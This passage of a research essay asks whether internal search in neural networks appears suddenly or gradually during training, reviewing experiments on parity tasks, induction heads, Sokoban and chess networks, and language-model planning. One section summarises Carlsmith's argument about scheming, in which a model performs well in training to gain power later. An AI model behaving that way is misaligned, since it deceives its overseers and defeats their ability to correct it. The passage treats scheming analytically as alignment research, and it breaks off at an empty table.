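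However, the analysis began at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which the model was already good at arithmetic. The ability first appeared before then, in the first 16% of training, and a transition lasting a few thousand steps could have happened in that period. The result is good evidence that heuristics can improve gradually once they exist, but weaker evidence about how they begin. It doesn't show heuristics turning into search, because the model was still using a collection of rules at the end of training.

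### When the steps in between are useful

Staircase-like tasks, in which harder skills build on easier ones, show how much it matters whether intermediate stages improve performance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on three parity tasks at once. The network had to give the parity of the first two bits of a 32-bit string, of the next two, and of all four. Four-bit parity is much harder to learn from scratch than two-bit parity, but a network can compute it by combining the two two-bit parities.

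The network began to learn the four-bit task right after it mastered the two easier tasks. When the researchers replaced the four-bit task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn. Liu and colleagues infer that the network had been using the easier skills to learn the harder one. Rewarding the intermediate steps shortened the plateau, but the network still learned the harder skill only after the easier ones, and then improved quickly.

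More varied training can have a similar effect. When Todd and colleagues mixed more groups into each algebra sequence, the plateaus became shorter even though the problems became harder.

For reinforcement learning, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, worked out how much time an agent saves by practising the parts of a task first. Animal trainers call this shaping. In their mathematical model, an agent makes T two-way choices per round and learns only from rounds in which every choice is correct. The full task combines K simpler tasks through an adjustable set of weights. If the agent masters the simpler tasks first, the total training time grows roughly as

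K · 2^(T−2) + P^(2−T)

The first term is the time to learn the simpler tasks, and the second is the time to learn to combine them. P is the agent's chance of getting a single choice right when it starts combining them.

For example, with two simpler tasks and eight choices per round, the first term is 128. If the combining weights start partly aligned with the correct ones (a cosine similarity of 0.5), P is about 2/3 and the second term is about 11, so combining takes roughly 8% of the time. If they start with no alignment, P is 1/2 and the second term is 64, so combining takes a third of the time. These shares are only approximate because the formula leaves out constant factors.

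Lee and colleagues also found that when the agent trained on the full task from the start, progress on one simpler task sped up learning on the others, even though the tasks had nothing in common. Each success made the agent more likely to complete a round and have something to learn from. Practising the simpler tasks separately first saved the most time when the rounds were long and the combining weights were initially poorly aligned.

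In some cases, nobody knows whether the intermediate steps would bring any benefit. Carlsmith discusses one such case, which involves a change of goal, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. The discussion is in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, where SGD means stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.

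Carlsmith uses Hubinger's example of a model whose goal is to get gold coins within the current training episode. Training might turn it into a model whose goal is to get gold coins over all time. The new model would have a reason to do whatever training rewards, because this would help it get more coins later. Gradient descent can't switch directly from one goal to the other, even though removing the time limit sounds like one simple change. The most natural gradual path would require each small increase in the time horizon to bring slightly more reward, and Carlsmith doubts that this would happen. The change is harder still if training must also build new machinery for strategic reasoning instead of redirecting what the model already has.

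Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection to the idea that training would create such goals because they lead to scheming. But a network has so many weights that training might find a gradual path anyway. The objection also doesn't apply if the model acquires a long-term goal for some unrelated reason. That goal could start to motivate scheming once the model understood its situation, even if training had never rewarded partial progress toward scheming.

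This argument is about the goals of a model that can already pursue them, so it is not direct evidence about how search forms. But the same distinction applies to the parts of a search mechanism, which may be useful only once the whole mechanism exists or may form earlier for unrelated reasons.

### The last connection

The best reply to this argument is that the parts of search must still be connected. Suppose a network already has a good proposer, predictor and evaluator, each of which developed gradually. Connecting them might involve few weights, so most of the benefit of search could appear suddenly.

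Some evidence supports this reply. Copying formed quickly once Singh and colleagues had supplied the second layer. When the agent in the shaping example starts combining, it has a 2/3 chance of getting each choice right, so only a 4% chance of getting all eight right. Its success rate on whole rounds would therefore rise from 4% to near its maximum in roughly the last 8% of training.

Whether the last step is sudden depends on how much a weak connection improves play. Imagine a Sokoban network that adds the search's rating of each push to the score from its heuristics. To correct a mistake, the search must outweigh the heuristics' preference for the wrong push. Suppose that preference varies evenly from 0 to 1 across positions, and the search contributes 1 when fully connected. The connection then corrects 10% of the mistakes at 10% strength and half of them at half strength. Training therefore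 favors a stronger connection from the start, and the network's play improves gradually.

If the preference were 0.8 in every position, the network's top choice would not change until the connection reached 80% strength, and then all the mistakes would disappear at once. The loss might still fall earlier and more smoothly than the number of mistakes, because many training methods use the probability that the network gives to each move, and even a weak connection would make the correct push somewhat more likely.

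The last step is also more likely to be sudden if several connections are missing. The predicted position must reach the evaluator in a form it can use, and the resulting rating must reach the right move. If both connections start weak and only their product matters, they behave like two parts in the product model, and each further connection lengthens the plateau.

A half-formed connection could make the network perform worse, because an evaluator that receives imprecise predictions might rate bad moves highly. Gradient descent would then weaken the connection, and search might form only after the predictions had improved, or not at all.

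A smooth training record is therefore weakest as evidence against search when the network already had good components and only needed a connection between them that improved performance from the start.

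## Allowing for search spread across many small changes

A search could also form without a visible jump if it develops through many changes, each too small to stand out. This can happen in two ways that produce the same loss curve.

In one case, staggered transitions, each change is sudden, but the changes happen at different times, so their sum is smooth. A Sokoban-playing network might abruptly learn to compare routes through corridors, later to compare orders for filling the targets, and so on through hundreds of kinds of position. In the other case, diffuse growth, a single structure spanning much of the network gradually strengthens throughout, with no jump in any connection, kind of position or group of examples.

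If a smooth training record comes from staggered transitions, scoring each kind of position separately or saving checkpoints closer together would make the individual jumps visible. If the search grew diffusely, these finer measurements would only produce more smooth curves, although someone who examined the final checkpoint might still find the search.

### A thousand small drops

Suppose training lowers the loss by 1 in total, through 1,000 changes that each lower it by 0.001. Each change lasts 1% of training, and their starts are evenly spaced, so a new one begins about every 0.1% of training and about ten are under way at any moment. Together they lower the loss by about 0.01 in each 1% of training. That rate hardly varies except at the very beginning and end, so the loss curve is almost a straight line.

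The loss would still fall in nearly a straight line if the changes started at random times. The number under way would mostly vary between 4 and 16, and the slope would vary with it, but the loss would typically deviate from the line by no more than about 3% of the total fall. The line would look the same if the changes didn't overlap, with each lasting 0.1% of training and starting when the previous one ended.

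However, the changes must happen at different times. If 100 of them depended on the same missing component and happened together once it formed, the loss would fall more than ten times as fast as usual for 1% of training. The example therefore fits some forms of search better than others. A general search mechanism that improved play in many kinds of position at once would cause a large drop in loss, whereas the small effects of one that took over case by case could be undetectable in the total loss.

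### Discrete skills and smooth curves

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used the same idea to explain a puzzle about large networks. Their average loss falls very predictably as developers add weights, data or training steps, yet particular abilities can appear suddenly. The model assumes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, which it has either learned or not learned. Some skills are useful far more often than others. The k-th most common is useful in a share of examples proportional to

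1 / k^(1+α)

where α is a positive number, and the network learns the common skills first. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is useful, the part of the loss that training can still remove after S steps is proportional to

1 / S^(α/(1+α))

The loss curve is smooth even though each skill is learned abruptly. With α = 0.4, doubling the length of training multiplies the number of learned skills by about 1.6 and reduces the remaining loss by about 18%.

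To test the model, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 parity subtasks, each depending on a different set of three bits out of 100. They used α = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the hundredth about one in 1,800. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

Liu and colleagues also treat skills as discrete but point out that the assumed learning times make sense only for plain gradient descent. They propose the Domino model instead, in which a network learns skills one after another. The average loss still falls smoothly, but faster. With the same α, doubling the training removes about 24% of the remaining loss.

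The year before the quantization model appeared, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) proposed in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that such hidden transitions are everywhere. They expected each circuit, a group of connected components that carries out one computation, to form abruptly because its components depend on each other. A large network contains many circuits that form at different times, so its loss curve would be the sum of many tiny transitions. In one of their small experiments, a network had to output the only number in a sequence that was 10 or higher. It learned a separate rule for each such number, and each rule produced its own sudden drop in loss. Nanda and Lieberum label the extension to large networks as speculation, and the extension assumes that circuits of this kind carry out most of what networks do.

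Real language data fit the discrete picture less well. Michaud and colleagues compared finished language models of different sizes on individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model predicts. The loss dropped at one model size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes. They call these tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, because several skills might each contribute a little to the same prediction.

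The hypothesis that models learn in discrete jumps is hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They say a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and they warn that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one training run for each model size.

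### Looking below the average

More recent experiments have tracked parts of the loss separately during training. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks that appeared at different frequencies. Each task's loss dropped sharply, while the weighted average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the median task's loss. The network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier.

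They also built 32 tasks that each combined two parities, one specific to the task and one common to all 32. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. On one of these tasks, the loss first dropped to half a bit, when the network had learned the task's own parity, and then almost to zero when it learned the common one. A network that knows only the task's own parity should have a loss of half a bit, because the answer must be 1 when that parity is 0, but the network can only guess when it is 1, which happens half the time.

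The parts of a search could be shared in the same way, since one predictor could serve many kinds of position. Performance would then improve together on all the positions where only the predictor had been missing, so its arrival would be easier to see. But a network doesn't always build on shared parts. Minniti and colleagues found that when composed tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as the simpler tasks they extended, the network learned the simpler tasks first. When the composed tasks appeared five times as often, it learned most of them first, apparently through direct shortcuts.

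For language models, the most direct evidence of staggered transitions comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026). The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens in context, fitted S-shaped curves to it, and released one million of these trajectories. They show fifty examples, five from each of ten stages of training. In each example, the loss falls from one level to a lower one within a limited stretch of training, and these stretches come at widely different times. But they picked examples with a strong signal, so the fifty curves don't show how many other tokens behave like this. An S-shaped curve can also fit a fairly slow change, so the width of each drop matters as well as its shape.

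Widely spaced checkpoints can make staggered changes look like a single change. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible example in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. In ordinary training, BERT's use of long and short stretches of context appeared to improve suddenly and simultaneously. When the researchers suppressed attention patterns that follow grammatical relations, the improvements came one after another, beginning with the longest stretches, while the loss on new text fell smoothly. But the ordinary model's improvements came later in training, when the researchers were saving checkpoints less often, so they may have been staggered too.

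Kangaslahti and colleagues searched for hidden transitions without deciding in advance which skills to look for. In their addition network, the average loss had levelled off by step 1,000. They split each example's loss by direction of movement and grouped similar curves. In 35.5% of these groups, the fastest acceleration came after step 1,000. The figure was 1.9% when they split the loss by individual weights, and zero when they grouped examples by ordinary loss curves.

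Their language experiment gives some detail on how abrupt the changes were, which that figure doesn't show. In a three-layer model trained on Wikipedia, they examined 26 directions of movement, and 22 contained at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. This supports the conjecture for small models. However, the method splits each example's loss as well as the average, so a test that scored only whole answers could miss the same changes.

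### Evidence of growth without jumps

Other measurements remain smooth even when researchers measure abilities separately instead of averaging over everything the model does. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tracked several abilities in one language model with probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. Two probes distinguished sentences that differed in a single word, one by moral content and the other by sentiment. Both went from chance to their final accuracy within one 1,000-step interval. Probes for grammar and for moral content that depended on several words together improved more gradually.

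A search also has to combine several pieces of information, so the probes whose accuracy rose gradually may be the better comparison. Still, a probe's accuracy is an average over many sentences, so a model that learned each construction suddenly, but at different times, would also produce a gradual curve.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) comes closer to measuring one structure. It examines repeating patterns in how language models represent numbers. For example, a pattern that repeats every two numbers separates odd from even, and one that repeats every ten tracks the last digit. The strength of these patterns and the accuracy of probes that read the same information both increased smoothly from the start of training, and neither measurement showed a transition. This is what diffuse growth should look like, but the measurements combine many numbers, so they could hide small jumps for individual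 numbers.

The same paper shows that the outcome depends on the task. Small transformers learned nine-digit addition smoothly. On a version that represented each number as a single token, one run jumped to good performance on new sums, while another with a different random seed never did better than chance.

An observer who finds no jumps can conclude only that any jumps were smaller than the measurement could detect. This doesn't prove that growth was diffuse, because a finer split might always reveal jumps.

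### Attention heads that do the same job

Diffuse growth of search would be more plausible if networks tended to build many copies of the same mechanism and add up their results, as they do with induction heads. Singh and colleagues, whose clamping experiments identified the parts of this mechanism, found that all eight attention heads in their network's second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. The network was right about 98% of the time with only the strongest head switched on, and also with only that head switched off, because the other seven together made up for the loss. Switching off any other single head made almost no difference, so a researcher who removed heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that most of them had no role.

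The heads became strong at different times, yet the network's loss dropped suddenly. One likely reason is that the first head to form could do nearly the whole task by itself, which left little for the others to improve. The heads also weren't separate copies, since several second-layer heads drew on more than one of the three first-layer heads that recorded the previous item.

The product model shows what copying can and can't do. Suppose a network contains m copies of a three-part mechanism and adds up their outputs. If u is the strength of every part, the total output is m·u³, and each part grows at the rate

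du/dt = (1 − m·u³) · u²

With all parts starting at 0.01, the results are:

| Number of copies | Wait until the total reaches 10% | Rise from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 2% |
| 8 | 96 | 4 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 20% |

With a thousand copies, each needs to supply only a thousandth of the output, so its parts stop growing at a strength of about 0.1, before their growth becomes fast. The rise then takes up a fifth of the time and hardly counts as a transition. Having eight copies, the number of heads in the experiment, makes little difference.

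The model assumes that all the copies start equally strong. If the parts of one copy started at 0.02, that copy would start growing rapidly after about 48 units of time, when the parts of the others had only about doubled. It would then remove most of the remaining error by itself, in a rise lasting about two units. Copying therefore spreads out the formation of a mechanism only if the copies stay evenly matched or each can do only a small part of the work.

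A search might be copied like this, because the layers of a transformer add their outputs to a shared running total. Several weak searches could each add their own ratings to the scores of possible moves. They could sit side by side in the same layers, or one after another in a deep network. But each would need enough consecutive layers to propose, predict and evaluate in order, which is more than an induction head needs. If the copies shared a predictor, any improvement in it would tend to improve them all at once, which would make a jump more likely.

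In this model, even a thousand equal copies have a long plateau unless their parts start fairly strong or are useful on their own. A diffuse search is therefore most likely in a network that already has many rough predictors and evaluators and only has to use each slightly better.

### The hypothesis behind developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability studies how structures form in a network during training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), the post that proposed this research programme, accepts that some knowledge forms outside transitions. Its working hypothesis is that enough knowledge forms in transitions to organise the study of networks around them. Ideally, researchers would detect a transition that was producing a dangerous ability or misaligned values, then intervene or stop the training.

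The programme draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory in which an ideal statistical learner can shift abruptly from one kind of solution to another as it receives more data. The post acknowledges that such a shift concerns a probability distribution over many possible networks, whereas a training run follows only one, but it conjectures that most of the sudden changes seen in training are still transitions in the theory's sense. A later review of the post questioned whether transitions should be the main focus, since the theory might explain how networks generalize even without them.

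The post lists four ways the programme could fail:

- Transitions could be too infrequent, with most important structures growing gradually.
- They could be too frequent, happening almost constantly somewhere in the weights, with no good way to pick out the important ones.
- They could be too large, involving so much of the network that researchers would have to interpret the whole of it again each time.
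- The structures they produce could be too isolated to combine into an understanding of the finished network.

A search that grew diffusely would be an example of the first problem, and one that formed through staggered transitions would be an example of the second. None of the later experiments measured search, but they give some support to both concerns. The token trajectories suggest a great many small transitions, while the number patterns and the gradual probes suggest that some structures form without any. The probing study found both abrupt and gradual changes in the same training run, so one answer is unlikely to hold for everything a network learns.

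Research on the subject has also broadened. A survey by Barez and colleagues lists developmental interpretability as one of six approaches to studying the insides of networks, and also covers how features form, consolidate and drift. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a distinct transition early in training, as a small model's text became coherent, and argues that finding such changes requires metrics designed to detect them.

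Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on developmental interpretability, expects transitions to come in a range of sizes, with the large ones easiest to find. Murfet has also said the programme could disappoint if there were a few large transitions, then a wide gap, and then only transitions so small that studying them would take a lot of computation or much better methods. If the transitions that matter for safety were all small, a developer could detect every large one and still miss them.

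Looking for small transitions requires frequent checkpoints, which is already a problem. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured their addition model every 20 steps, and they name the need for frequent checkpoints as one of the two main obstacles to using their method on larger models. Saving a checkpoint every 20 steps in a 143,000-step run like that of Pythia-6.9B would produce 7,150 checkpoints, which would take up about 100 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

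## Comparing with networks known to search

Experiments on addition, parity and induction heads show how fast other mechanisms form, but none of those mechanisms is a search. Three studies provide more direct evidence. In each, researchers showed that networks trained to play Sokoban plan internally, then examined the networks' checkpoints.

### Reading a plan inside a Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues studied an agent with the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) architecture. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with one cell for each square. Before each move, the network runs through all the layers three times, updating every cell from its neighbours. After training on 250 million moves, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind used in training.

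The researchers suspected that the agent planned in terms of individual squares. For each square, they asked whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. They trained linear probes, which predict the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in one cell. They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a probe misses real events or predicts false ones. For boxes that the agent would later push up, a probe on the second layer scored 0.91. The same kind of probe on the board itself scored 0, so the information came from the network's own processing.

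The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends during the first few moves of a level. In some levels, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new route.

The agent also made better plans when it had more time. The researchers forced it to stand still at the start of a level for a number of "thinking steps". In the test levels, an obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. When the corridors had length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without thinking steps, but at length 14 it needed three thinking steps to solve that many. A search that extends a route a few squares at a time would produce this pattern.

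Finally, the researchers changed the plans. They made levels with a short and a long route, then altered the memory cells so that the short route read as unused and the long route as planned. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent walked the long route in 90–99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56–81%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 28–34% of cases for walking and 4–32% for pushing, so the plans influence what the agent does.

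### Plans and thinking time emerged together

Bush and colleagues then examined checkpoints saved every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. They trained new probes on each checkpoint and measured how well the probes could decode the agent's plans. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each checkpoint solved with five thinking steps than without them.

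The two measurements were strongly correlated. The agent began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once its plans could be decoded fairly well with the probes. Its ability to improve a plan during thinking steps also appeared early in training, around when those steps began helping it solve more levels.

This is good evidence that the plans and the benefit belong to one process, but weak evidence of how quickly that process formed. The main plot shows one measurement against the other, with a point for each checkpoint and no time axis. It would look much the same whether the agent took 3 million moves or 40 million to get from one end to the other. When the researchers plotted the probe scores over time, most of the rise came early in the 50 million moves. The scores were still somewhat lower at that point than in the finished agent, so slower improvement followed.

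The probe scores have another weakness as a measure of timing, because they depend on how the agent behaves as well as on what it has planned. A barely trained agent moves erratically, so even a perfect reading of its memory might not predict where it will be 20 moves later. Part of the early rise in scores may therefore reflect steadier play. The thinking-step measure also depends on skill, because an agent that can hardly solve any levels has little to gain from more time. The experiments that altered plans avoid both problems, but the researchers ran them on the trained agent, not on the series of checkpoints.

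### A longer run of the same architecture

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC network of the same design for about 2 billion moves, eight times as long. They measured how much its success rate rose with eight thinking steps instead of none. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million moves (3.5% of the run). It grew a little more until 200 million, then stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly shrank on medium ones.

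The benefit of forced thinking steps can shrink without the network losing its ability to plan. The trained network often walks in a circle before it touches a box, and its plans improve faster during these detours than at other times. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early detours, so the network seems to use the detours to gain time. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that it became better at judging when to think on medium-difficulty puzzles. It would then benefit less from forced steps, while its planning stayed the same or improved.

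The network's success rate changed on a different schedule:

| Moves of training | Standard levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 million | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2,000 million | 99.3% | 76.6% |

On medium levels, more than a third of the final success rate came after the benefit from thinking steps had mostly formed. The later gains could come from better heuristics, a stronger search or both, and the success rate can't distinguish these cases. The reported learning curves also have large error bars and pronounced oscillations, which would make a modest jump hard to see.

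### Whether the network compares alternatives

A network could repeatedly improve a single plan without comparing it with another, which would not count as search as defined here. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues leaned towards the view, with low confidence, that the DRC network works this way. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The benefit from thinking steps also did not match the number of positions that a standard search program had to examine.

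*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same trained network, found stronger signs of comparison. It identified 59 channels in the network's memory that store planned paths. Each channel holds one number per square, and a high number means, for example, that a box on that square should move right. When the researchers erased what these channels carried over from one move to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

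The researchers then traced how the weights build a plan:

- **Proposing:** weights that respond to boxes and targets start short path segments next to them.
- **Predicting:** other weights extend a segment by one square at a time, in the direction in which a push would move the box.
- **Evaluating:** walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a segment and erase it.
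- **Selecting:** where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. The network's representations of both routes were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. So, at least in cases like this one, the network represents alternatives and selects between them.

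Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with its own goal-directed search. However, it applies an unusual standard: it selects routes that connect a box to a target, but doesn't represent their length. It normally selects short routes because they connect sooner. When the researchers started two routes and left each two squares short, the network selected the one of length 13 over the one of length 7.

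The design also matters for the argument about sudden formation, because the four parts of this search aren't separate. The weights that extend a path also carry the negative numbers that erase it, so prediction and evaluation share many of their weights. A search that shares weights this way may need fewer separate parts than it has functions, and in the product model fewer parts mean a shorter plateau.

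### How sharp the change in the weights was

The same study contains the most direct measurement of a search mechanism during training. Taufeeque and colleagues followed the winner-takes-all connections through checkpoints from the whole run. They averaged two groups of weights. One group, "self", connects the channels for a direction to themselves, and should be positive if each direction reinforces itself. The other, "cross", connects channels for different directions, and should be negative if the directions suppress each other. They combined the two averages into one measure:

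(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The paper reports that the self and cross averages both stayed near zero for the first 10 million moves, while the measure was about −1. Between 10 and 19 million moves, the self average became positive and the cross average became negative. The measure reached +1 at 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training, and the paper describes this change as sharp.

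The change in the measure would look sharp even if the weights had changed slowly, because the division removes the effect of their size. If self is −0.001 and cross is +0.001, the measure is −1. If self then moves to +0.001 and cross to −0.001, the measure becomes +1, although each weight has moved by only 0.002. By the end of training, self had grown to about 0.5 and cross was about −0.2, and the measure was still +1. It takes that value whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however weak the connections are.

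In fact, the measure can lie strictly between −1 and +1 only while self and cross have the same sign. The width of the jump is therefore the time between the two changes of sign. An invented example makes the problem clearer. Let both averages move in perfectly straight lines from the first move to the last, with self crossing zero at 10 million moves and cross at 19 million:

| Moves of training | Self | Cross | Normalised measure |
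|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0025 | +0.0019 | −1 |
| 10 million | 0 | +0.0009 | −1 |
| 15 million | +0.0013 | +0.0004 | +0.5 |
| 19 million | +0.0023 | 0 | +1 |
| 1,000 million | +0.25 | −0.10 | +1 |
| 2,000 million | +0.50 | −0.20 | +1 |

This example has no transition in the weights, yet it reproduces the reported values: near-zero weights at first, a swing from −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million moves, and final strengths of about 0.5 and 0.2. At 19 million moves, when the structure would count as complete, self would have less than half a percent of its final strength, so those connections would hardly suppress anything.

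The real weights probably did not grow in straight lines. The researchers steadily reduced the size of the training steps, which tends to make the weights change more early in training. Most of the benefit from thinking steps had also appeared by 70 million moves, when self in the straight-line example would be 0.015, or 3% of its final value. That seems too weak for a selection mechanism that the network relied on. An early surge in the real weights is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the network's behaviour, not the normalised measure.

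Without the division, the two averages changed less abruptly. They started near zero and had the right signs by 19 million moves, so the pattern of connections appeared early, but its strength kept growing for the remaining 99% of the run. That growth would count as a transition only if most of the final gap of about 0.7 between self and cross opened within a short stretch.

The claim that the change took less than 1% of training also depends on how long the researchers chose to train. The 9 million moves between the two sign changes are about 0.5% of a 2-billion-move run, but would be 3.6% of a run as long as Bush and colleagues'. They are 47% of the 19 million moves it took to reach +1, which is closer to the product model's figure for two parts (39%) than for three (2%). This comparison is rough, because a change of sign isn't the same as a rise from 10% to 90%.

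The researchers also report that the path-extending weights and the winner-takes-all weights emerged in distinct phases, but they give figures only for the winner-takes-all weights, which do the selecting. Separate curves for both would help show whether the two parts must form together. If the path-extending weights had reached a useful strength long before the selecting ones, prediction would have been useful without a finished search. The timing also rests on a single run, because the researchers followed only one network through training. They found similar mechanisms in four others trained from different random seeds, but compared those after training.

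### Transformers that search graphs

Like Sokoban networks, some small transformers have a known search mechanism. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained them on graphs, which are sets of points connected by one-way links. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. The difficulty depended on look-ahead, the number of links the network had to follow before it could tell the right path from the wrong ones.

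Whether a search formed depended on the training data. Most randomly generated graphs needed a look-ahead of only one or two, and a network trained on them did poorly at five, even though its training included such cases. The researchers then designed a set of graphs on which heuristics would fail and in which every look-ahead was equally common. A network trained on these became nearly perfect. Another network, trained only on look-aheads up to 12, managed 13 and 14 but nothing beyond that.

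To learn how the trained network worked, the researchers altered its attention and its inputs and traced which changes mattered. They concluded that it stores, for every point in the graph, the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets. If point 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, merging their sets adds 5 to the set for 1. The distance covered can double with every layer. This comes close to the definition of internal search, since the network computes where the available paths lead and selects one that reaches the goal.

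The reconstructed mechanism comes from networks that were already trained, so it doesn't show how quickly the merging developed. Since each layer can double the network's reach, that reach might grow in stages from 2 links to 4 and then to 8 if training brought the layers into use one after another. An averaged score could blur those stages together. The networks also had more trouble learning on larger graphs, and adding weights didn't help, so a larger model won't necessarily learn to search.

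*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) addresses learning more directly. It proves that continuous-time gradient descent can train a two-layer transformer to carry out depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another. The trained network also works on graphs it was not trained on.

The proof depends on carefully arranged training data that contains worked examples of the search. The network writes down each point it visits, including dead ends, and reads this record before choosing the next point. Much of the search therefore happens in the written output, and only the choice of the next point happens internally. An observer could follow the development of search in such a network by reading its output at each checkpoint, but a search that stays inside the network leaves no such text.

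Ma and Sojoudi also show that extra layers can provide internal look-ahead. For three or more layers, a transformer with k layers can look ahead by

1 + 2^(k−3)

links, which is 2 links with three layers, 5 with five and 17 with seven. This result concerns what such networks can represent. Their proof of learning covers the two-layer case, in which the network has no need to look far ahead.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* cites work by Ivanitskiy and colleagues (2023), who trained small transformers to solve mazes and found internal maps of the mazes. A network could use such a map either to search or to follow heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that earlier work on mazes, Othello and chess identified what networks represent but did not explain the algorithm that uses those representations.

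### Chess networks

That description also covers McGrath and colleagues' 2021 study of how AlphaZero acquires chess knowledge. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, combines a neural network with a search program. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while the search, which programmers wrote, explores sequences of moves. Curves for the network's chess concepts can show when it learned concepts that a search could use, but they can't show a search forming inside it, because the system had one from the beginning.

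*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tracked how a chess network learned the rules of the game during training, but did not track look-ahead. The network first learned to move its own pieces. It then learned to produce one legal move on familiar kinds of boards, later on unfamiliar ones, and finally to recognize all the legal moves. Accuracy improved mostly early in training, then rose more slowly to near-perfect. Knowing the legal moves is part of proposing candidate moves, and this knowledge improved without needing search to make it useful. This fits the view that some parts of search can develop on their own, although the result doesn't show that the network went on to compare moves.

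The best-known evidence of look-ahead in a chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that its network represents moves a few turns ahead and uses these representations to choose its next move. They did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, so the result shows that prediction influences its choice, but not that it performs a full search. Bush and colleagues also note that the study did not investigate a wider ability to plan.

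Two later studies, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), also deal with learned look-ahead in chess networks. The second reports that learned preferences can override this look-ahead before the network produces a move. All three studies examined finished networks, so their results can't show whether look-ahead appeared within a few thousand training steps or deepened throughout training.

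### Planning ahead in language models

Language models sometimes prepare for a word before writing it. In an example from Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a model about to write "accountant" can choose "an" instead of "a" if it already represents the word "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if the representation both leads the model to write the word and shapes the text before it.

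They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and planning increased with size. Models with 4 to 8 billion weights were less successful but already had early forms of the mechanism. When writing rhyming couplets, models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found a similar trend in three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In larger models, information compatible with a plan appeared at the break before a new line of verse. The strength of this information and the layers that held it differed considerably between families.

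A series of model sizes can't replace a series of checkpoints, because each size is a separate model at the end of its own training. Planning might appear suddenly in every model large enough to learn it, yet increase smoothly with size if the larger models learned more kinds of planning. It could also grow slowly within each model but seem to appear suddenly between two sizes, if only the larger model had trained long enough to pass the test.

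*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. On programming tasks, both versions planned some answers and improvised others. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning refined the planning but did not create it. A training record of that stage alone could therefore show no abrupt change, even though the model could plan throughout.

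The study also found cases in which the model had several competing plans and selected the wrong one. This is closer to internal search than preparing for a single word, since it involves choosing among alternatives. However, two versions of a model are too few to determine whether planning formed gradually or suddenly. They show only that it formed before the first one.

### The cases side by side

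The table lists the networks with evidence of internal search or planning, along with what researchers know about its development.

| Network | Evidence of search or planning | What researchers tracked | Shape of the curve | Checkpoint spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
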